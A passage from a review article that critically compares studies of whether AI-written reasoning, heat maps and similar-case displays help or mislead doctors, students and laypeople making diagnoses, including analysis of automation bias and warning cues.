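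Percentages also had a drawback. When the AI was right and gave no explanation, students placed 85.7% on the right medicine if they saw percentages and 89.0% if they saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues treat the two formats as carrying the same information, but the percentages also named the AI's second choice, which gave students an alternative to consider.

### Which students lost most

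When the AI recommended a wrong medicine to students who had begun with the right answer, they ended up giving the right medicine a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. When the AI agreed with these students, the explanation added almost nothing, because they were already close to certain. For students who began with a wrong answer, correct advice raised that probability to 74.6% without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

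Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by how accurate and how confident their first estimates were. The net effect in the table is the average of the other two columns, weighted 73% and 27%.

| Students' first estimates | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| Accurate but unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
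| Inaccurate but confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Inaccurate and unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The accurate but unsure students, whom the researchers called "humble experts", were the only group for whom explanations did more harm than good overall. This is plausible because someone who knows the answer but doubts herself is easy to talk out of it. But the analysis was exploratory, the "experts" were students with above-average scores, and the researchers found no significant link in their regression between competence and harm when the AI was wrong. The net loss of 0.7 points is too small to support a policy of hiding reasons from good but hesitant doctors.

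Khanna and colleagues nevertheless estimate that showing explanations to everyone would be worth $1.82 billion a year worldwide, and that showing them only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. Both estimates extrapolate from exam questions and assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error. They also contain mistakes. With those inputs, a gain of 3.3 percentage points comes to about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure.

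The calculation does not support the claimed advantage of selective explanations either. It applies the less competent students' gain of 4.7 points to every diagnosis, although half the doctors would see no explanations under that policy. Averaged over all doctors, the gain would be about 2.4 points, less than the 3.3 from explaining everything to everyone.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Spitzer and colleagues | Khanna and colleagues |
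|---|---|---|
| Participants | Practising radiologists | Medical students |
| Task | Name a diagnosis from text and scans | Weigh five medicines from text |
| What the reasoning was compared with | No AI, a short answer or a ranked list | A recommendation without reasons |
| Accuracy of the advice | 80% with step-by-step reasoning, 75% and 65% with the other displays | 73% with and without explanations |
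| Outcome | Share of diagnoses that were correct | Probability on the right medicine |
| Reasoning when the AI was right | Radiologists followed slightly more of the advice than with short answers | Gain of 6.3 points |
| Reasoning when the AI was wrong | Little difference from short answers, much better than the list | Loss of 4.9 points |

Across the experiments, written reasoning made both groups somewhat more willing to accept correct advice, and because the AI was right most of the time, overall accuracy went up. GPT-4 by itself outscored every group of radiologists, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to improve their results, whether or not they judged the reasoning well.

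The studies disagree about how reasoning affects doctors when the advice is wrong, and much of that disagreement comes from what they compared reasoning with. Spitzer and colleagues' claim that reasoning helps doctors correct errors depends on a comparison with the ranked list, which did unusually badly. Khanna and colleagues compared an explained recommendation with an unexplained one. The nearest equivalent to an unexplained recommendation in the radiology experiment is the short answer, and compared with that, reasoning made no clear difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice. However, radiologists in those two groups each saw only four or five wrong answers, so the experiment could hardly have detected a harm of the size that Khanna and colleagues found.

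The participants probably also differed in how much they could check. A radiologist can check the scan to see whether the mass is where the AI places it, which gives her evidence independent of the AI's argument. The students had only the question text, which GPT-4o had also read, and their own knowledge, which was weaker than the model's on average. Radiologists who saw short answers or step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of the wrong advice, while the students mostly followed it even when it came without reasons. This comparison is rough because one experiment counted final diagnoses and the other measured probabilities. It also leaves out the radiologists who saw the ranked list and followed most of the wrong advice.

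Spitzer and colleagues' experiment does not justify their broader claim that written reasoning helps doctors detect errors better than a short answer does, and Khanna and colleagues' does not justify theirs that it harms practising doctors. Khanna and colleagues' design better isolates the effect of explanations, because the advice was equally accurate with and without them, but Spitzer and colleagues' participants were more like the clinicians who would use such a system.

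### Related experiments from 2026

Three experiments from 2026 bear on the disagreement, although none repeats either design. The closest is a *Nature Medicine* study in which laypeople and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI answers reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% without explanations and 21.1% with them. Correct answers with explanations raised accuracy by 13.4%, more than correct answers alone. Khanna and colleagues found the same pattern in students.

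Results differed for the physicians in that study. AI advice improved their accuracy by 25.8% without explanations and by 17.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did help their confidence match whether they were right. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, while Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the persuasive effect fades sharply with training, "though not completely". These results suggest that Khanna and colleagues' finding may not apply fully to practising doctors. They also do not support Spitzer and colleagues' finding that reasoning improves accuracy.

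Reasons that look well supported can still persuade experienced doctors of a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

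The physicians were more likely to follow the AI when they thought a source supported its answer. When they had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support and 34.0% of the time if they did not. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 8 of 23 decisions if they saw support and in 23 of 25 if they did not.

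Chanda and colleagues did not assign physicians to see good or bad sources, so the result does not prove that the sources changed their minds. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. No group saw the answers without sources, so the experiment also can't show how much the sources added to the advice.

The sources gave some indication of whether the AI's answer was right. For 192 questions, three physicians judged whether the sources supported the answer, and the researchers took the majority view. The reported percentages imply that physicians saw support for about 85% of the AI's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. Apparent support was therefore about 1.9 times as likely with a right answer as with a wrong one. This ratio is higher than the 1.3 to 1.4 for reasoning about entrance-exam questions, but lower than the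 2.8 needed to justify the students' trust.

An AI's written reasoning can help people both accept its right answers and recover from its wrong ones when they have everything they need to check it in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, which tests reading and logic. People who saw a language model's explanation along with its answer agreed with more of its right answers than people who saw only the answer (89.2% against 62.5%), and recovered from more of its wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%).

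An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation. The choice between a statin and a fibrate, however, depends on a treatment rule that is not in the question. Even on the LSAT, people who were given explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

### What newer models change

Both experiments used models well behind those of late 2026. The students received advice from GPT-4o, and Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Their article dates the fieldwork to November and December 2025, but Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same effects in a preprint in March of that year, so the radiologists must have taken part earlier.

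The net benefit of explanations depends on how often the AI's advice is right. In Chanda and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 92.7% of multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly without looking anything up. If explanations still added 6.3 points when advice was right and subtracted 4.9 when it was wrong, the net gain at that accuracy would be about 5.5 points instead of 3.3. An implied accuracy of 88.2%, which was too high for GPT-4o on the students' questions, would be too low for GPT-5 on the dermatology questions.

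However, a high score on exam questions does not show how far to trust a model with new patients. On open-ended questions from case reports published after its training, GPT-5 was right only 77.1% of the time, so a trust level of 88.2% would again be too high. Doctors could easily carry over the confidence they gained on routine cases to unusual ones.

The sizes of the two effects may also change over time. Doctors who come to trust a model's answers without explanations have less to gain from its reasoning when it is right. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may become harder to catch, because stronger models tend to fail on harder cases and can argue better for a wrong answer. If a model is 92.7% accurate, a doctor would see about one mistake in every 14 answers and so get little practice in noticing them.

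## How expertise and the form of the explanation change the effect

Before developers attached written reasons to medical AI, they mostly explained image models with pictures, such as heat maps and similar past cases. The *Nature Medicine* study that found different effects in laypeople and physicians compared these pictures with written explanations. Earlier trials had tested the pictures on clinicians.

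### Heat maps and similar cases

The most common visual explanation is a heat map made with Grad-CAM. An image model processes a scan in layers and then gives each possible diagnosis a score. Grad-CAM calculates how much each region, as represented in one of the last layers, raised the score for the chosen diagnosis, and shows the result as colours over the scan.

A heat map shows which region of an image influenced the model's output but not why. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. If the colour covers the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist will look there for a sign of melanoma. If she finds one, she will assume that the model used it and take this as confirmation of what she was looking for, although the model may have responded to a surgeon's pen mark in the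 same area.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether heat maps would protect clinicians from a badly biased model. In the trial, 457 US hospital clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They worked on two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the advice came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it treat an age of 80 or over as a sign of pneumonia. About half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the advice.

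Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each kind of advice.

| Advice | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to biased advice, and the margin of error (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. The maps for the biased models highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. A careful reader could have taken this as a warning, but few clinicians seem to have done so.

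*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2024) reports a trial in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw a local explanation, which marked the relevant area on the patient's own X-ray. The others saw a global explanation, which showed a typical example of the condition from another patient. When the advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

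Marking the patient's own X-ray made correct advice more useful and saved time. But neither form of explanation protected physicians much, since they were wrong in about three-quarters of cases when the advice was wrong. The trial can't show whether either form was better than no explanation, because every physician saw an explanation.

### Explaining a melanoma in a dermatologist's terms

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues tried to close the interpretability gap by building the explanation into the model. Their system first checks a magnified image of a mole for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge or white lines. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. The clinician sees a list of the detected features and an outline around the area where each appears. The listed features determine the diagnosis, so this explanation is more faithful than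 a paragraph written afterwards. However, it doesn't show how the model recognised each feature.

In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed moles in three phases: first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles they classified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, then to 73.2% with the explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant (P = 0.34).

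The explanations had a much larger effect on attitudes. Compared with AI without explanations, they raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, including when it was wrong (67.9% against 63.0%), though the difference for wrong advice could be due to chance. This is a poor result for a display meant to help clinicians tell good advice from bad, because their trust increased without a clear improvement in their decisions.

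In the third phase, clinicians also learned how certain the AI was, so the explanation was not the only change. This information does not seem to have influenced trust, which averaged 6.95 for high-confidence predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. The fixed order of the phases is another weakness, because practice or tiredness could have affected the later results.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely performed it did best with AI without explanations and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. This may be because clinicians need to know what a feature looks like before they can check whether the AI has identified it correctly.

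*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up study that tracked dermatologists' eye movements, did find a significant gain. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations (P = 0.013), although 20 of them did worse. This 2.8-point gain is not far from the 0.9-point gain in the earlier study, and together they suggest that explanations of this kind help specialists a little.

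### What 51 imaging studies add up to

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Heat maps remain the usual choice. Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, appeared in 20 of the studies, more than any other method, and 37 used some technique that scores the importance of different parts of the input.

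The reviewers rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 31 a high risk. (These add up to 52, so the review has miscounted somewhere.) Small samples explain many of the poor ratings. The median study had 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated every study with fewer than 10 as high-risk, though they admit their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

The table counts only studies that measured an outcome explicitly.

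| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The results for decisions look better than they are because some studies compared AI with explanations to no AI. For example, Ud Din and colleagues count a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with the AI's prediction and a heat map explaining it. But the prediction alone raised accuracy to 87.7%. The heat map added 0.8 points, which was not significant.

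This study was one of the eight with a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, but did not affect trust. In a third study, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and heat maps as part of their workflow and did not change their diagnoses. The other low-risk studies included surveys of how useful or satisfying clinicians found explanations, so a low risk of bias did not always mean that a study tested decisions well.

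Only six studies explicitly tested what happened when the AI was wrong. In one, clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases that had been deliberately misclassified. The two positive results came from systems designed to make clinicians question the AI's advice.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude in their review that explanations based on examples or medical concepts have more promising effects on decisions than heat maps. The melanoma follow-up fits that view, since its explanations used medical concepts. But in Prinster and colleagues' comparison, physicians did better with marks on the patient's X-ray than with an example from another patient. The review mostly compares studies that used different tasks, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the explanation's form alone.

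### Four ways to explain a skin diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested visual and written explanations in the same experiments. The detailed figures below come from this paper, the preprint of the *Nature Medicine* study. Columbia DBMI's account of the article published in August 2026 gives the same main results for laypeople.

The researchers recruited 623 laypeople, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. After a short tutorial, the laypeople decided whether each photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians and students had the harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, mostly of atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma that affects the skin. Everyone judged 12 photographs. The AI was right on 10 of the laypeople's 12 and on an average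 of 9.5 of the physicians' 12.

Each participant saw one of four displays:

- **Plain prediction:** the AI's diagnosis and confidence figure.
- **Heat map:** the same photograph with a Grad-CAM overlay.
- **Similar cases:** three images with the predicted diagnosis that the model's internal measurements placed closest to the photograph.
- **Written reasons:** a few short bullet points in support of the diagnosis.

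A separate image model made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, then wrote a post-hoc explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to list only reasons it was certain of. It had no option to reject the diagnosis, so it gave reasons for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones. They acknowledge that their instructions may also have made the text sound more confident.

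### Laypeople followed the AI in both directions

Laypeople classified 69.7% of photographs correctly without AI and 75.8% with it. The table gives the change for each display in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

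The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would happen if each display in the table simply made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions than the display above it did.

Compared with the plain prediction, written reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. Neither difference was significant by itself (P = 0.18 and 0.11), but the gap between right and wrong cases was significantly wider with written reasons (P = 0.035). This is the best evidence that they made laypeople defer more to the AI.

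Written reasons still gave laypeople the largest average gain, because the AI was usually right. At these rates, written reasons would produce more correct answers than the plain prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But counting correct answers treats every mistake as equally serious, and a patient who accepts a wrong argument that her melanoma is harmless could lose far more than another saves by avoiding an unnecessary appointment. Most of the overall benefit of AI came from laypeople recognising harmless moles. Their accuracy on these rose by 11.1 points, but their accuracy on melanomas hardly changed.

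Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness, so that laypeople's responses could be compared with the explanations' quality. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons raised accuracy by about nine points more than similar cases did and about 11 or 12 more than heat maps did. People seem to have found poor written arguments persuasive, but not poor pictures.

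Explanations that the dermatologists rated highly could also mislead. When the AI was wrong, highly rated written reasons lowered accuracy by 12 points more than highly rated heat maps did. In one case, the image model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis with signs including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole did look uneven, so a layperson who checked the statement against the photograph would have found it true. To spot the error, she would have needed to know that harmless moles can look uneven too.

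Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that prose is persuasive because it leaves the reader little work. Readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar cases themselves, but a list of reasons already connects what is in the photograph to the diagnosis. The list can also change how people see the photograph, because someone who has just read about an irregular border is more likely to notice one. This account fits the results, but the experiment did not measure effort or perception.

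### Physicians gained from the AI but not from the prose

Without AI, physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three suggestions was right in 16.1%. AI advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table gives the estimated gains for each display, adjusted for differences between the physicians.

| Display | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three |
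|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar cases | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

MIT IMES reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true for the first diagnosis, but clinicians given heat maps did better when all three suggestions counted. The plain prediction's 8.1-point advantage over written reasons was also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 20.7 points in its favour to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons. The difference is not significant with either the P value of 0.268 in the preprint's text or the 0.205 in a supplementary table, which fits the interval better.

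Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written reasons (correlation 0.494) than without AI (0.084). When the AI was wrong, the other displays weakened this match for physicians, but written reasons did not. For laypeople, written reasons weakened it in those cases.

This benefit is promising but rests on little data. The P value reported for the correlation of 0.494 implies only about 26 data points, probably one for each physician. A correlation can also be high when every physician is overconfident, as long as the more accurate ones are more confident.

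### Were the physicians really resilient?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors by relying on their own training, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. If both groups were as accurate on these cases as on the rest, physicians would have started with the right first diagnosis in only 11 or 12 of every 100 cases with wrong advice, and laypeople would have started with the right answer in about 70.

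Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease, she suspects ringworm, and the AI suggests atopic dermatitis. If she switches to atopic dermatitis, she has followed wrong advice, but her score is zero before and after. The laypeople had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up the right one, which lowered their accuracy.

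The physicians were also slow to accept good advice. When they used the AI, their first diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 79%. Even if all their correct first diagnoses came in cases where the AI was right, they put its diagnosis first in at most 42% of those cases. They often listed it second or third, which is reasonable when several diagnoses are possible. But a physician who usually keeps her own first choice will seem to resist bad advice even if she can't tell it from good advice.

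Xu, Hu and colleagues gave medical students the same photographs as the physicians, so the comparison between these two groups does not depend on task difficulty. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they got wrong every case that the AI got wrong. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (P = 0.037). It was also higher among participants who knew less about skin disease.

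That comparison supports the idea that expertise matters, but the definition of deference does not distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each case would get both cases where the AI's advice was wrong wrong themselves 78% of the time, and so could meet the definition without deferring. A layperson who also ignored the AI, but had a 69.7% chance of being right on each photograph, would get both wrong only 9% of the time. Students who know less dermatology may therefore appear more deferential simply because they make more mistakes.

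The same weakness affects the study's finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI. Among laypeople, their initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest. Less skilled people may well depend more on AI, but even without its help they are also more likely to make mistakes on the cases it gets wrong, so the definition of deference accounts for some of the difference.

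Clinicians in other trials had higher starting accuracy, and wrong AI advice did mislead them. Accuracy among Jabbour and colleagues' participants fell about 11 points from 73.0% when the advice was biased. Prinster and colleagues' physicians were right only about a quarter of the time when the advice was wrong, and the clinicians in the first melanoma study agreed with most of the AI's errors. The tasks differed, and Jabbour and colleagues' participants included nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but together these results make it unlikely that medical training alone protects people from wrong AI advice.

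Xu, Hu and colleagues' results show that prose explanations caused no visible loss of accuracy among physicians in a task that most of them found very hard. To show that physicians can resist bad advice, the researchers would need to count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, regardless of their initial diagnosis. They would also need cases that physicians can often solve alone, so that bad advice could lower their accuracy.

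### When the AI's answer comes first

The researchers also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Human-first participants made a diagnosis alone, saw the output and then decided again. AI-first participants saw the output with the photograph, made a diagnosis and then reconsidered it after the output disappeared. Everyone made two decisions per photograph, so a difference between the groups could not come from one group having an extra chance to think.

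Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders, differing by 0.5 percentage points among laypeople and 2.0 among physicians. Neither difference was significant, but reliance can differ even when accuracy is equal.

A larger share of participants usually deferred to the AI when it came first. Among laypeople, the increase averaged 8.4 points across the four displays but was not significant for any display after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points and occurred with written reasons. When physicians answered first, they had resisted the AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI quotes lead author Orson Xu as saying that written explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians.

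If the researchers divided the 153 physicians evenly among the eight combinations of display and order, each group had about 19 members, and an increase of 19 points would be three or four people. The researchers also singled it out as the largest of four increases, and the largest of several results from small groups tends to exaggerate the true effect. The definition of deference is less of a problem here because random assignment should have made the physicians in both orders about equally knowledgeable. However, groups this small can easily differ by chance.

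The results from Xu, Hu and colleagues give good reason to suspect that physicians are more vulnerable when they read the AI's prose before they have thought about the case. The researchers call this "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but that is too strong, because a change in clinical workflow would need support from other tests.

### Reasons that test a belief and reasons that form one

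Xu, Hu and colleagues propose that experts and novices use the same explanation for different purposes. A physician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against what she knows, while a layperson has no firm opinion and uses the reasons to form one.

Suppose the AI diagnoses Lyme disease from a photograph of a round rash, citing the ring of redness around a clearer centre. A layperson can see the ring, so the reason seems true and the diagnosis seems to follow. A physician who suspects ringworm knows that it also forms rings, so the explanation prompts her to look again for scaling at the edge, which is typical of ringworm but not of a Lyme rash.

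The order results fit this account, because a physician who sees the AI's argument first may not have formed a hypothesis yet, so she would read the argument more as a layperson does. The first melanoma study fits it too, since the clinicians who knew most about dermoscopy gained most from a list of dermoscopic features. The account is also compatible with He and colleagues' finding that shuffled reasons for an insulin dose affected junior doctors most.

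However, a physician can only test an explanation well if she knows enough about the condition. In Xu, Hu and colleagues' task, the physicians' first diagnosis was usually wrong. Comparing the AI's reasons with a wrong diagnosis could lead them to reject good advice, which may be one reason they rarely put the AI's correct diagnosis first.

The results for explanation quality also fit this account poorly. Written reasons were the least helpful display for physicians whether or not the dermatologists had rated the reasons highly, and physicians resisted wrong advice regardless of explanation quality. If physicians were testing the reasons, good ones should have helped them more than bad ones. They may have largely ignored the written reasons, but the groups were small, so a real effect of quality could have gone undetected.

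A simpler explanation for why experts change their minds less is that they may be as easily persuaded as novices but start with stronger beliefs. Suppose an AI's argument divides two readers' odds on their own diagnoses by four. A specialist who was 90% sure goes from odds of 9:1 to 9:4, or 69%, and keeps her diagnosis. A layperson who was 60% sure goes from 3:2 to 3:8, or 27%, and switches. If this explanation is right, an unsure expert would be easy to mislead, as Khanna and colleagues' accurate but hesitant students seem to have been.

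An experiment could help distinguish whether experts test the AI's reasons or merely start with stronger beliefs. Experts and novices would estimate the probability of a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's advice. The AI's diagnosis would stay the same, but some readers would get sound reasons and others would get reasons with a medical error. If experts test the reasons, the flawed version should move them much less than the sound one, while novices should respond similarly to both. If experts merely start with stronger beliefs, both versions should change their odds by about the same factor.

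It would also help to vary expertise within the same person. Researchers could ask a dermatologist to judge both skin photographs and chest X-rays, or teach laypeople to recognise some conditions but not others. Under the proposed mechanism, flawed reasons should persuade people less in areas they know. Eye tracking could then show whether they return to the image to check each stated feature, as someone testing a belief should, or only read the reasons.

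## Displays and workflows meant to make clinicians check

A hospital might try training clinicians to question AI if medical expertise only partly protects them from wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The results appeared in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

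The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations, and could also consult their usual resources. Half of the physicians saw unaltered recommendations, which the researchers treated as error-free. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

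| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole 14-point loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Participants didn't have to look at the AI's advice, but about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician.

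The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may simply reflect the lack of good advice in the three flawed cases. Physicians could have recognised and ignored every error and still scored below the other group, which had the help of good advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, though not enough to prevent the loss.

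Long experience also does not fully protect clinicians from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

### Learning from outcomes

Clinicians who use a system for months might learn its weaknesses from their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled 30 of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and 30 less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

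The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
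| | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless (118 physicians) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with the favourable label and 17 with the unfavourable one. To test the labels, she only had to compare the two groups' recovery rates, which would typically have been about 70% in both (19 of 27 and 12 of 17). With so few patients, the rates could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so a physician might reasonably have kept some faith in the labels.

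The physicians' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. Among patients with the unfavourable label, each physician treated about 11 on average and left 19 untreated, and the two groups recovered at about the same rate. Yet the physicians' average rating of the drug was nearly half the maximum score. The AI's predictions can't fully explain this rating, because the AI had predicted that these patients would respond poorly. Vinas and colleagues call the mistake an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The study had no comparison group without labels, so the AI's contribution to the illusion is unknown.

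The task was also much simpler than medical practice. The physicians had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so many may have assumed that it had. Still, the experiments give a reason to doubt that clinicians will discover an AI's errors just by working with it. In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability were significantly linked to how often they gave the drug, so a questionnaire would not have identified those most at risk.

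### A traffic light beside the answer

Software can warn clinicians at the moment of decision, rather than relying on what they remember from a course. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried this in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training took part, and the recommendations came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. As in the earlier trial, there were six cases, three of them with planted errors, and physicians could choose whether to consult the advice.

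The control group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them realistic expectations. Beside each recommendation, they saw a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating for that case, averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who received these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

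A physician with limited time can use such a light to decide which recommendations to check, but it helps only if the other models tend to detect ChatGPT's mistakes. Some evidence suggests that models are good at finding errors. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) describes a test with simulated discharge summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the planted errors and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, while oncology specialists found 47.8% on average.

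Planted errors may be unusually easy for models to catch, though. When researchers alter a sound recommendation, any competent model might detect the error, perhaps even the model that wrote the original. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would be green despite the error.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average across cases with right and wrong advice. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, the cues added about 15 points there, which would be substantial protection. But the cues could also have encouraged physicians to use more of the sound advice. Since the two cues always appeared together, the trial can't show which one worked.

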